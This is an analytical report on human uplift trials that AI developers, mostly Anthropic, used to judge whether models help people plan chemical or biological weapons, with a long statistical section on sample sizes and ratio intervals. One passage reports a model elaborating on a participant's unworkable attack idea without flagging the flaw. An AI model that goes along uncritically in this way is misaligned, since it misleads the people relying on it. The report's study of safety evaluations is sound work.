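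By April 2026 almost everything about the test had changed. Anthropic recruited biologists with PhDs, although the CB-1 threshold concerns people with basic technical backgrounds, and asked them to write a laboratory protocol for a known virus. It would consider the result notable if the protocols written with the model averaged fewer than 1.8 of 18 possible critical failures. This avoids the ceiling and comes closer to measuring whether the work would succeed. But the bar doesn't take the control arm's results into account. Biologists who could meet it without AI would also meet it with a model that contributed nothing, so it is a standard for the finished protocol and not a measure of uplift.

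Anthropic also set numerical thresholds for expert red-teaming. Specialists rated the help they got from Mythos Preview from 0, meaning nothing beyond textbooks and simple searches, to 4, meaning rare insights of the kind a world-leading expert might offer. Anthropic would treat a median rating of 2 as a meaningful signal of CB-1 ability. For CB-2, it wanted a rating of 4 from at least a third of the experts, and from no fewer than three. The scale is clearer than the phrase "significantly help" because it describes each level of help in words, though the ratings are still opinions.

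None of these bars is in the policy itself. A commenter on *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking*, a 2025 forum post, was puzzled that the model report contained so many objective bars when the policy left the threshold undefined and included the admission "we are uncertain how to choose a specific threshold". In the 2026 policy, which is no more specific, Anthropic writes that it cannot yet say in detail beforehand which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. In October 2024, it had dropped its commitment to tests specified in advance, arguing that such tests may miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one.

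Those are good reasons to replace old tests, particularly in biology, where models have outgrown them quickly. But a company can still publish the bar for its next trial before the trial begins. The ratios for Opus 4 were public in advance, even if only because an earlier report had used them.

### Ruling in, ruling out and the precautionary rule

In 2025, Anthropic set separate bars for ruling a dangerous capability out and ruling it in. A rule-out test sets a performance target that any dangerous model should reach, so the developer can be confident that a model that misses it is below the capability threshold. A rule-in test needs a higher bar and a more realistic task, because passing it has to establish that the model has the capability. Anthropic describes rule-in tests as much harder to run because they typically involve human uplift trials. In one long virology exercise for AI agents,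 a score below 50% ruled the capability out, a score above 80% ruled it in, and anything in between called for further evaluation.

The decision about safeguards then depends on how a company treats the scores in between. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of spring 2025, Anthropic could release a model with its ordinary safeguards only if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. In effect, the company would treat a threshold as crossed unless it had ruled this out. Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was within the range Anthropic had called acceptable, but the company judged it too close to the bar to rule the capability out. It released the model under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which include filters against weapons-related requests and tighter security, and stated that it had not determined whether the model had crossed the threshold.

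The case for this rule is that missing safeguards could do far more harm than unnecessary ones. Unnecessary safeguards cost some money and block some harmless questions, and the developer can remove them later. Missing safeguards might contribute to a mass-casualty attack. If *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, *H* the expected harm that safeguards would prevent if it is, and *C* the burden they impose, safeguards are worth having whenever *p* × *H* is greater than *C*. If *H* is a thousand times *C*, a probability above 0.1% is enough, and no trial of twenty people could bring the probability down that far by itself. Ho and Berg reached a similar judgment about Opus 4. They found no strong evidence in the existing tests that AI could enable amateurs to develop a biological weapon, but they thought the danger plausible enough that Anthropic was "largely justified" in adding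 the protections.

The precautionary rule also improves a developer's incentives. If a company had to add safeguards only after a test had ruled the capability in, it would benefit from running a small, noisy trial, which rarely proves anything. Under the precautionary rule, an inconclusive result leaves the company with the more expensive safeguards, so it has a reason to test properly. This works only if outsiders can see what counts as ruling the capability out, since a company that chooses its own threshold can set it too high.

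One objection is that the rule makes the trial's result matter less. Once the safeguards are in place, learning that the model has crossed the line changes little, so the developer has less reason to pay for a trial. This has largely happened at Anthropic. The company writes in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 that it has "conservatively treated" earlier models as having CB-1 ability, and that with the protections already present, settling whether they do is "less consequential". It ran no uplift trial on Opus 5, explaining that expensive tests are unlikely to change the assessment of a model that does not advance the frontier. That is a sensible way to spend a testing budget, but it also means that more than a year after Opus 4, the company still found it difficult to say with full confidence whether a model had crossed its lower threshold.

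A trial can still be useful when a developer is certain to apply safeguards, because it indicates how much damage a user could do after getting past the filters, and so how strong the filters need to be. A developer that wanted to remove the safeguards would also need evidence that they were unnecessary. Both uses require a good estimate of uplift, but not a verdict on the threshold.

The precautionary rule is easiest to follow when the next set of safeguards is ready and practical to apply. At the higher threshold, Anthropic has recently relied on its best judgment instead. In 2025 it said it could rule out the need for the next level of protection above ASL-3. In June 2026 it judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and added that without safeguards the model could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers.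 Under the rule Anthropic used for Opus 4, that doubt might have been enough to treat CB-2 as crossed. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a later version, agreed that the model was unlikely to have reached the threshold. It objected, however, that the decision depended too heavily on subjective evaluations, which may have involved fewer than ten experts.

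## The uplift trials that developers have reported

Anthropic ran most of the uplift trials that developers have published. It has changed the design so often since early 2025 that few of its results can be compared with one another.

### Anthropic's acquisition-planning trial

In May 2025 Anthropic reported the trial it had used to judge Claude Opus 4 and a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4. It recruited participants through two contractors, SepalAI and Mercor, and put them in groups of 8 to 10. One group had only the internet. The others also had a version of Claude without safeguards, which had research tools and could reason for longer before answering. Participants could use any software, but Anthropic gave them no guidance on how to use it. They had up to two days to write their acquisition plans, which Deloitte graded.

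The control arm averaged 25% ± 13%, the group with Sonnet 4 averaged 42% ± 11%, and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63% ± 13%. Dividing each model group's average by the control average gives ratios of 1.68 and 2.52. Anthropic published 1.70 and 2.53, and rounding easily explains the difference. Both ratios use the same control arm, so if its 8 to 10 participants happened to be unusually weak planners, both models would look more helpful than they were.

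Anthropic does not define "±" for this trial. It could be the standard deviation, the standard error or half the width of a confidence interval. With about nine people in an arm, a standard deviation of 13 points would mean a standard error of only about 4, so the average is about three times as precise under the first reading as under the second. Elsewhere in the same model report, Anthropic gives the share of harmful requests that Opus 4 handled safely as 98.43% ± 0.30%. The 0.30% cannot be a standard deviation, because a yes-or-no outcome at that rate has a standard deviation of about 12 points. This suggests that the 13% also describes uncertainty about the average, but the evidence is weak because different teams at Anthropic ran the two tests.

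The Sonnet 4 score may be too low because participants used an earlier version of the model, which Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the one it released. Anthropic called the results initial and planned further testing, which it did not expect to change its decision.

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) added that people with the Claude 4 models made substantially fewer critical failures than the control arm. It also described a 2024 pilot in a real laboratory, in which eight people carried out basic biology procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic saw no sign of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, even without Claude. The company took this as a hint that hands-on skill may be less of a barrier than many experts think. The pilot was too small and its procedures too easy to show much more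 than that. When the piece was published, Anthropic was helping to pay for a larger laboratory study.

### The decision to activate ASL-3

The trial was one of several pieces of evidence. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team tests each model and reports on its capabilities, and a second team critiques that report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide which safeguards the model needs.

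The Opus 4 trial found an uplift ratio of 2.53, just under the 2.8 that Anthropic had called acceptable. The ratio would have reached 2.8 if the control arm had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%. In a group of ten, that would happen if just one person scored 25 points lower.

The other tests gave conflicting results. Deloitte's specialists questioned the models over three days and found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of acquiring a weapon, but still made errors that would have stopped many attackers. Several outside testers told Anthropic that the model was qualitatively different from any they had tried. On two long virology exercises for AI agents, it scored 0.83 and 0.72. The first score, the best of five attempts, was above the 0.80 threshold that Anthropic had set for ruling the dangerous capability in. But on 33 questions about biological weapons, Opus 4 outperformed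 human experts on only 17, one fewer than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet and well below the threshold of 27. Anthropic considered this test unreliable because people had graded the answers.

Anthropic activated the ASL-3 protections as a "precautionary, provisional action". A stricter reading of its own evaluation thresholds might have led it to a firmer conclusion, since one virology exercise had produced a rule-in score. The safeguards would have been the same either way.

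Sonnet 4 kept the ordinary safeguards, called ASL-2. It scored 0.55 and 0.635 on the two virology exercises, in the middle band where Anthropic's rule called for further evaluation, so the company needed other evidence to place the model below the threshold. It had the trial's ratio of 1.70 and Deloitte's opinion that Sonnet 4 performed much like Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The trial may therefore have mattered more for Sonnet 4 than for Opus 4, which would probably have received the extra safeguards on the red-teamers' findings alone.

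### Counting critical failures

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview in its later virology trial. Biologists with PhDs but no background in weapons or biodefense spent 16 hours writing a laboratory protocol. Graders marked the protocols against a 96-point rubric and counted the critical failures. Anthropic published the results for all three models in April 2026, in the model report for Mythos Preview.

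| Arm | Size | Days in which to use the 16 hours | Average critical failures, out of 18 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.5 | 10 people | 4 | 5.6 |
| Internet only, run with Opus 4.5 | 11 people | 4 | Not stated in the text |
| Opus 4.6 | 10 people | 3 | 6.6 |
| Mythos Preview | 12 people | 3 | 4.3 |
| Internet only, run for the later models | 6 people | Not stated | Not stated in the text |
| Mythos Preview working alone as an agent | 5 runs | Does not apply | 4.0 |

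The participants with Mythos Preview missed the threshold of fewer than 1.8 failures by a wide margin. None wrote a complete protocol, and the best attempt had two critical failures, the same number as the best attempt with Opus 4.6.

It is harder to tell how much the model helped. Anthropic writes that the Mythos Preview arm did "significantly better" than the control arm, but does not report the control arm's average, any measure of spread or the statistical test in the text. Online summaries of the model report supply some of the missing figures. *Section 2* gives average scores from the accompanying chart of 0.27 for the control arm and 0.68 for the model working alone. *Claude Mythos Preview* puts the control arm at 11.6 critical failures, though it also gives 6.5 for Opus 4.6 where Anthropic has 6.6, so its figures may be readings from a chart. If 11.6 is about right, the model prevented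 more than half of the critical failures that biologists would otherwise have made, which would be a large uplift even though the model fell far short of the bar.

Comparisons between the models are also uncertain. People with Opus 4.6 made one more critical failure on average than people with Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 may have been less helpful, but the Opus 4.5 group had an extra day, and Anthropic warns that different conditions could explain some of the differences. The drop from 6.6 to 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview is better evidence of a real improvement because it is larger and both groups had three days, though the groups had only 10 and 12 people.

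In the five runs without a human, Mythos Preview did at least as well as the median biologist who was using it, so the biologists seem to have added little. A developer could then estimate the treatment arm's result cheaply by running the model many times as an agent, and spend most of its recruiting budget on the control arm. Anthropic instead put twice as many people in the treatment arm as in the control arm.

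In a second exercise, ten biologists with similar training had up to 16 hours with Mythos Preview to develop a scenario for a catastrophic biological attack. Anthropic would have considered the result notable if one participant had produced a plan that outside graders judged credible, substantially improved by the model, and clearly better than earlier models' results. No participant produced such a plan. The graders noticed that the model sometimes elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without pointing out the problem. Anthropic also called this exercise an uplift trial, but describes no group that worked without the model. It reports that specialists in separate sessions could consistently construct largely feasible scenarios.

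Expert red-teaming gave a higher result. More than a dozen specialists gave Mythos Preview a median rating of 2 out of 4, the level Anthropic had called a meaningful signal of CB-1 ability. Two biologists gave it a 3 and nobody gave it a 4. Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether the model had crossed CB-1, and applied filters and access controls regardless. It judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, mainly because the model showed weak scientific judgment on open-ended problems.

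Human tests take longer than automated ones, so all of these used an earlier version of Mythos Preview, which had no safeguards. Anthropic compared its scores on automated tests with the final version's and was satisfied that it was about as capable in the relevant ways. Most developers would face the same problem, since a trial that starts once the final version is ready will usually finish after the planned release.

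### Teams and tabletop exercises

In June 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two forms, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5, with looser safeguards, for vetted users. The model's tests no longer included the virology trial. By then Anthropic was treating its strongest models as if they had crossed CB-1, and most of the new human tests concerned CB-2, the threshold for replacing a world-leading specialist.

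One of these tests kept a control arm. Seven chemists with PhDs worked on a chemical-weapons scenario with the model, and three had only the internet. Anthropic reports that the uplift "clustered at moderate" and that the model gave significant uplift over the control arm, but it publishes no scores for either arm and doesn't say whether "significant" means statistically significant. With groups this small, a standard test that compares ranks can reach significance only if the chemist without the model does better in at most one of the 21 possible pairings of a chemist who had the model with one who did not.

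For biology, Anthropic formed five teams of three, each with a biologist, someone with operational experience and a skilled user of AI. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic again describes no control arm, so the uplift is the teams' own estimate of how much the model helped.

What Anthropic called its strongest evidence about CB-2 came from a harmless exercise. Six biologists, each paired with an AI specialist, had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop from an invented disease. Three specialized in plant disease, two of them world-leading experts on the relevant fungus, and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, or 72.5 on average.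 Anthropic wrote that access to the model appeared to have "nullified the difference in specialist knowledge".

All six teams had Mythos 5. This makes the result more impressive in one respect, because the generalists were competing with specialists who also had the model's help. But nobody did the task without the model, so the trial doesn't show whether specialists had an advantage for the model to remove. If the two groups were equally good at the task with or without the model, generalists would take the top two places by chance in one in five such contests. The graders' estimate of the time saved suggests that the task was hard without AI, but it doesn't show that specialists would have found it easier than generalists.

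Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2. It still put extra restrictions on biology in the public version and gave only vetted users access to the model's full biological abilities. It described the remaining risk from novel weapons as low but "higher than for any previous model", with significant uncertainty.

### Later models, with and without trials

Anthropic skipped human tests for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 because the model did not advance the frontier. On automated biology tests, Anthropic found Opus 5 about equal to Mythos 5 and sometimes slightly better, but it relied on other evidence that Mythos 5 was still the stronger model in this area. The judgment that Opus 5 had not crossed CB-2 therefore depended partly on the human exercises with Mythos 5, and on Mythos 5 being the stronger model.

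For Claude Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September 2026, Anthropic lists "expert red teaming and uplift trials" among its methods. The results it reports from tests with people come from red-teaming and a second crop exercise, with no group that worked without the model. The crop exercise had two specialist teams and three generalist teams. This time the specialists scored slightly higher overall, but the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure, and the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists. Anthropic concluded that generalists largely overcome the gap in expertise, but that specialists keep a modest edge because they notice small technical problems. This conclusion is more cautious than the one about Mythos 5, and it is consistent with both exercises. With five or six teams, the order could easily change from one run to the next.

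Expert ratings of Mythos 5.1 also varied. Two chemists rated its help 3 out of 4, and a third rated it 0. The biologists' median rating was 2, and those who had also tested Mythos 5 rated the new model no higher. Anthropic also had some of its science fellows attempt the weapon-design exercise for the first time, and their plans were rated only marginally feasible.

Anthropic was inconsistent about whether the model had crossed the lower threshold. In the model report's summary, it wrote "we judge that the model has CB-1 capabilities". A few pages later it wrote, as it had about Opus 5, that this was difficult to say with full confidence. After the automated tests it wrote only that the model's capabilities "may cross" the threshold. The safeguards were the same under all three descriptions, but a reader who saw only the summary would think that Anthropic had settled the question.

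The most recent release in the series came on 9 November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the public version again has strong biology safeguards, and organizations doing biomedical research can apply for access to the other version. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review, quotes the main results. Participants worked for 16 hours on one of two scenarios, about either viruses that infect bacteria or rare-earth elements, and 27 of 32 said they could not have finished in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model. No submission so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

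The estimates of the time needed without AI, 72.5 working days in the Mythos 5 report and 15 in the Mythos 5.2 report, cannot be compared because the tasks were different. The drop therefore doesn't show that the newer model is far less useful. The increase from 8.4 to 15 is more informative if Anthropic used the same scenarios for both models, although it still relies on a grader's guess, since nobody did the work without AI.

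Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2. Mowshowitz agreed, but wanted to know what higher number would have changed the decision, and doubted that this kind of testing would reveal a dangerous step before it happened. His first complaint is stronger, because the 2025 trials had cutoffs, even if poorly explained, that a reader could compare with the results, while the estimate of 15 days has none.

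### Meta, OpenAI and other developers

Meta ran a trial before any of these, described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Teams of two had six hours to write a fictitious plan for a biological or chemical attack. Some teams had no formal training and others had moderate scientific or operational experience. The control teams used the internet, and the other teams also had a Llama 3 model with web search, tools for running code and a library of several hundred scientific papers. Specialists scored each plan on qualities such as accuracy and likelihood of success, then reconciled their scores through a structured process.

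Meta found no significant uplift overall, for either model size, or for either type of weapon. It judged the risk from release to be low and published the models' weights, which it cannot take back. Meta says a power analysis in a preliminary study showed that the sample was large enough. But it doesn't report the number of participants, their scores or the smallest effect the trial could detect, so outsiders can't check this claim.

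OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also made precautionary decisions, neither of which required a human uplift trial. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it treated the system as having High capability in biology, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The following month, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning level set somewhat below the company's first threshold, and it took precautions while it continued testing.

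Amazon reported in 2025 that it had tested its Nova Premier model with uplift studies, benchmarks and red-teaming, and had found the model safe to release.

### What the model reports state and omit

The table lists the main trials and exercises up to September 2026. Several lack a control arm but are included because developers used them to make the same kind of decision.

| Model and task | Arm sizes | Outcome | Spread | Bar | Decision |
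| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3, attack plan | Not stated | No significant uplift | Not stated | Not stated | Weights published |
| Opus 4, acquisition plan | 8–10 in each | 63% against 25% | ± 13 points in each arm, undefined | Ratio of 2.8 or less acceptable | ASL-3 as a precaution |
| Sonnet 4, acquisition plan | 8–10 in each | 42% against 25% | ± 11 and ± 13 points, undefined | Ratio of 2.8 or less acceptable | ASL-2 |
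| Mythos Preview, virology protocol | 12 against 6 | 4.3 critical failures; control average not stated in the text | Not stated in the text | Fewer than 1.8 failures | CB-1 safeguards; CB-2 not crossed |
| Mythos Preview, attack scenario | 10, no control arm | No plan both credible and highly uplifted | Not stated | One such plan | As above |
| Mythos 5, chemical scenario | 7 against 3 | "Moderate" uplift; no scores | Not stated | Not stated | CB-2 not crossed; extra safeguards |
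| Mythos 5, attack scenario | 5 teams, no control arm | Moderate to high uplift, by the teams' own account | Not stated | Not stated | As above |
| Mythos 5, crop disease | 3 teams against 3, all with the model | Two generalist teams ahead of all the specialists | Not stated | Not stated | As above |
| Mythos 5.1, crop disease | 3 teams against 2, all with the model | Specialists slightly ahead | Not stated | Not stated | CB-2 not crossed; extra safeguards kept |

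Some of the gaps are deliberate. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that certain thresholds and results were too sensitive to publish, and that it shared its full assessment with outside testing partners. Sensitivity does not explain every gap, because it is hard to see how an attacker could use what "±" stands for, the average score of a control arm or the number of people in Meta's trial.

Developers could just as safely publish how participants ended up in each arm. Anthropic calls its 2025 trial "controlled" but does not mention random assignment in its accounts of that trial or of the virology and chemistry trials. It may well have randomized all three. If it did not, some of the measured uplift could come from differences between the people in each arm, and recruiting more participants would not remove that error.

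## Sample size, variance and the precision of an uplift ratio

Recruiting more people reduces random error. How quickly that error shrinks depends on how much scores vary and, for an uplift ratio, mostly on the control arm.

### An interval for a ratio

An uplift ratio combines two averages, each with its own standard error (s/√n for an arm of n people with standard deviation s), and the arithmetic is easiest on a logarithmic scale, where division becomes subtraction: ln(T/C) = ln T − ln C. A small error in an average changes its logarithm by roughly the error divided by the average. Squared standard errors of independent quantities add up, so

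SE(ln R) = √[(SE_T / T)² + (SE_C / C)²]

Here T and C are the averages of the treatment and control arms, SE_T and SE_C are their standard errors, and R is the ratio T/C. The 95% interval runs from R/k to R × k, where k = *e*^(1.96 × SE(ln R)).

In the invented trial of 40 beginners, each group's standard error of 4.5 points is 8.6% of the treatment average (52) and 11.2% of the control average (40). Combining these gives 0.14, which makes the factor 1.32. Dividing and multiplying the ratio of 1.3 by this factor gives an interval from about 0.99 to 1.7. This just includes 1, or "no uplift", as the interval for the difference just included zero.

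If the outcome is success or failure, the squared relative standard error for an arm with *a* successes among *n* people is 1/a − 1/n. When successes are rare, the 1/a term is much larger, so precision depends almost entirely on the number of successes. In the eight-week laboratory trial, 4 of 77 people with AI and 5 of 76 without it completed the core tasks, a ratio of 0.79. The formula gives an interval of 0.22 to 2.8. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports 0.24 to 2.62, using a method better suited to small counts. A trial of 153 people that counts only completed tasks can therefore be less precise than a trial of 18 that gives partial credit for unfinished work.

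### Three meanings of "± 13%"

Anthropic reported scores of 63% ± 13% with Claude Opus 4, 42% ± 11% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 25% ± 13% in the control arm of its acquisition-planning trial, but did not define "±". The intervals around the uplift ratios depend heavily on what the symbol means. The table shows each model's uplift ratio and its interval under each possible meaning, assuming nine people per arm.

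| If "±" is | Implied standard deviation in the control arm | 95% interval for Opus 4 (ratio 2.52) | 95% interval for Sonnet 4 (ratio 1.68) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The standard deviation | 13 points | 1.7 to 3.6 | 1.1 to 2.5 |
| Half the width of a 95% interval | 20 points | 1.4 to 4.4 | 0.9 to 3.0 |
| The standard error | 39 points | 0.8 to 7.5 | 0.5 to 5.3 |

(With groups this small, statisticians would normally replace 1.96 with a slightly larger number, which moves the top of the narrowest Opus 4 interval to 3.7 or 3.8.)

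Anthropic considered the risk acceptable up to a ratio of 2.8, which lies inside all three intervals for Opus 4. The trial therefore could not show whether the true ratio was above or below 2.8, and Anthropic was right to say that it could not rule the capability out. Assuming that every value of ln R was considered equally likely before the trial, the probability that the true ratio exceeds 2.8 is about 29% if 13 is a standard deviation and 36% if it is a half-width.

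The meaning of "±", which Anthropic did not define, matters more for Sonnet 4 because that model kept the ordinary safeguards. If Anthropic was reporting standard deviations, the trial puts Sonnet 4 below 2.8 with some margin, which supports releasing it with those safeguards. If it was reporting half-widths, the interval extends to 3.0, and the trial alone does not establish that Sonnet 4 is below 2.8.

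The standard-error reading is hard to believe because it implies a standard deviation of 39. If scores run from 0 to 100 and average 25, the standard deviation cannot be much more than 43, and it gets that high only if everyone scores either 0 or 100. A standard deviation of 39 would need almost the same pattern, which is unlikely in a trial where graders gave partial credit and every participant made a critical failure. It is harder to choose between the other two readings. In Anthropic's test of harmful requests, the margin of 0.30 points corresponds to about 6,600 independent prompts if it is a half-width and 1,700 if it is a standard error. Anthropic used tens of thousands, so a half-width fits better there. The staff who ran the uplift trial may have followed the same convention, but that is a guess.

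About 86% of the variance in the Opus 4 ratio, on the log scale, comes from the control arm. Both arms have a margin of 13 points, which is a much larger share of the control arm's score of 25 than of the Opus 4 arm's 63. Any trial that reports a ratio and has a low-scoring control arm will have this problem.

### Detecting uplift and placing it against a bar

Planning a trial to detect a difference takes one formula. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, each arm needs

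n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d² ≈ 16 × (s/d)²

where d is the true difference between the arms, 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. This is where the figure of about 45 for the invented trial comes from.

The formula can also be solved for the smallest difference that a trial of a given size will usually detect. A trial with nine people per arm and a standard deviation of 13 has 80% power to detect a gap of about 17 points. With a standard deviation of 20, the detectable gap is about 26 points. Opus 4 produced a gap of 38, so the trial was easily large enough to show that the model helped people write plans. The trial could also show that Opus 4 helped more than Sonnet 4, because their averages differ by 21 points and the interval for that difference excludes zero whether "±" means a standard deviation or a half-width.

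Measuring the ratio precisely takes far more people. For an interval of about 10% on either side of a ratio of 2.5, Anthropic would have needed about 130 people per arm if the standard deviation were 13, and about 310 if it were 20.

A developer may not need that much precision if it only wants to know whether the model is above or below a bar. The required trial size then depends on the distance between the true ratio and the bar. The table assumes a control average of 25, a standard deviation of 13 in both arms, and 80% power.

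| True ratio (invented) | People per arm to detect any uplift | People per arm to show that the ratio is below 2.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 18 | About 10 |
| 2.0 | 6 | About 25 |
| 2.5 | 4 | About 190 |
| 2.7 | 3 | About 1,800 |

Larger uplift is easier to detect. But the required sample size grows without limit as the true ratio approaches the threshold, because the formula divides by the square of the distance between them on the log scale. No affordable trial can classify a model that is almost exactly at the threshold. A framework therefore has to state in advance how the developer will treat such a model, as Anthropic's precautionary rule did.

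*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter significance level, 0.005, for new claims about AI's effects, and planning for a modest effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when nobody has measured the effect before. Together these require roughly 170 to 300 people per arm, while the median study that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners had 110 people in total. The stricter level makes sense for a claim that AI raises productivity, where a false positive could mislead a whole field. It suits a weapons test less well, because missing a real effect is the worse mistake there, and the stricter level makes that more likely unless the developer recruits about 70% more people.

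Significant results from small trials also tend to overstate the true effect, which statisticians call the winner's curse. With 20 people per arm and a standard deviation of 20 points, the gap between arms has to reach about 13 points to be significant. If the true gain is 6 points, any significant result in the model's favor will be at least double that. Developers that publish all their results, significant or not, avoid most of this distortion.

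### Where the variation comes from

Differences between participants are usually the largest source of variance in a trial. In the control arm of the laboratory trial, people who did better on a test of nonverbal reasoning were more likely to grow cells successfully (odds ratio 1.95, interval 1.11 to 3.44). The estimate for people with AI was almost the same, 1.84, but its interval ran from 0.94 to 3.62, so it was not statistically significant. Because the two estimates are so close, this difference in significance does not show that AI made reasoning ability matter less.

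**Graders.** Two specialists may give the same plan different marks. Reliability is the share of the variation in marks that reflects real differences between plans, and *Principles and Guidelines* suggests a minimum of 0.70. At that level, a trial needs 1.43 times (1/0.70) as many participants as it would with perfect grading. If two graders mark every plan and the developer averages their marks, reliability rises to about 0.82 and the multiplier falls to 1.21. Adding a second grader can cost less than recruiting more participants, although biodefense specialists are also expensive. Anthropic did not publish how well the graders of its acquisition plans agreed, although it distrusted its weapons-knowledge questions because people had graded them.

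A rubric with different items or weights would produce a different ratio from the same plans. Confidence intervals normally leave out this effect of the rubric because they cover only the variation expected with new participants. Deloitte's updated rubric changed the ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet by a factor of 1.37. If 13 is a standard deviation, the confidence interval's whole margin for chance on the Opus 4 ratio is a factor of 1.44, only slightly more than that change.

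A model can answer the same question differently each time. Running it repeatedly without a person is an easy way to estimate how much this affects results. In Anthropic's five solo runs of Claude Mythos Preview on the virology protocol, the number of critical failures ranged only from three to five. A participant asks many questions over 16 hours of use, so some of the variation averages out.

#### Repeated measurements and teams

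Many trials collect several scores from each person. Somebody who does well on one question will probably do well on the next, so these scores should not be counted as independent observations. With m scores per person and a correlation of ρ between them, the effective number of observations is the total number of scores divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If nine people each answer 20 questions and the correlation is 0.3, their 180 scores are equivalent to about 27 independent ones. Extra questions soon add little, since even an unlimited number would raise the effective number of observations only to 9/0.3, or 30.

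A team of three that writes one plan together gives a trial one result, so the five teams of three in Anthropic's Mythos 5 attack exercise produced five observations, not fifteen. If people in the same room share what they learn, their scores are correlated even when they write separate plans.

#### Skewed scores

A few very high scores can dominate an average. In a survey of 18 Anthropic staff about Claude Opus 4.5, the median estimated productivity gain was 100% and the mean was 220%, so the nine highest estimates must have averaged at least 340%. A new sample with one fewer very high estimate could have a very different mean, and the usual formulas for confidence intervals are unreliable for a sample this small.

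Analysts often reduce the influence of extreme scores by reporting the median or averaging logarithms. This is reasonable when the question is about typical staff. In a misuse trial, however, the few people who gain most may be the ones who matter, so a developer should publish the individual scores, or at least the highest, next to the average.

#### An old control arm

In the virology trial, Anthropic compared its newer models with Opus 4.5, which it had tested earlier under different conditions. When a developer compares a new model's users with people from an old trial, any change in recruitment, timing, grading or the internet becomes part of the measured difference. If such changes typically move a trial's scores by 5 points, the difference between two trials has an error of about 7 points (5 × √2), even with thousands of people in each.

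The Opus 4.5 trial had its own control arm, so a better comparison is between each model's uplift over the control arm in its own trial. Any change that affected both arms of a trial equally then cancels out. But the result depends on four averages instead of two, so its standard error is about 1.4 times as large. A developer that expects to compare successive models would do better to run them in the same trial, as Anthropic did with Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.

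### Getting more from the same people

If the developer wants a precise uplift ratio and the arms have similar standard deviations, the control arm should be larger than the treatment arm by about that ratio. With 18 people and the Opus 4 averages, putting 13 in the control arm and 5 in the treatment arm would make the ratio's standard error only about 8% smaller than an even split would. Equal arms are best for estimating a difference, but moderate imbalance increases the standard error only slightly. Anthropic's split of 12 and 6 in the virology trial makes it 6% larger than an even split would.

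Pairing can help much more. Each person does one task with the model and a similar one without it, which removes most of the variation between individuals. In the invented trial, if the correlation between a person's two scores is 0.6, about 20 people could replace the 90 that a two-arm design needs for 80% power. However, people who use the model for the first task carry what they learned into the second, and the two tasks must be equally hard. Pairing therefore suits short, separate problems better than a two-day plan. For longer tasks, the developer can pair people with similar pretest scores and randomly give the model to one member of each pair.

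Covariate adjustment uses the same kind of information during the analysis. A covariate is something measured before the trial begins, such as a reasoning score. If its correlation with the outcome is *r*, adjusting for it cuts the required sample to about 1 − r² of the original. A correlation of 0.5 reduces the sample by a quarter, and one of 0.7 reduces it by about half. The analyst should choose the covariates before seeing results, and with nine people per arm can adjust for only one or two.

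A developer can also balance the arms on such measures at the start. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which reports interviews with practitioners, lists prior experience with AI as a candidate. For reasons of space, the laboratory trial balanced its arms only on whether people preferred morning or afternoon sessions, which probably did little for precision. Finding out whether the model helps skilled users more than unskilled ones is much harder than balancing the arms. *Principles and Guidelines* estimates that such a comparison needs about four times the sample, because each group contains only half the participants and the analyst has to subtract one uncertain uplift from another.

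#### Scoring the steps

Recording how far people get is more informative than recording only whether they finish. The laboratory researchers divided four of their tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI arm than of the control arm reached the step. When they modeled each person's progress, they estimated a probability of between 81% and 96% that AI helped on each task, whereas success rates had shown no significant difference on any task.

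The 21 steps are weaker evidence than 21 independent favorable results would be, because the same people appear at every step and must pass the earlier steps to reach the later ones. Step scores also bring back the problem of partial credit, because an attacker who stops at the second-to-last step has no weapon, although getting further is still useful evidence about how a model helps.

#### Pooling tasks

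The same researchers also combined all five tasks in a hierarchical model, which estimates an effect for each task but pulls the estimates towards one another, most strongly for tasks with little data. For the core sequence, the ratio changed from 0.79 (confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62) to 1.32 (credible interval 0.69 to 2.35). The margin shrank from a factor of 3.3 to 1.8. The trial would have needed nearly four times as many people to narrow the margin that much through recruitment alone.

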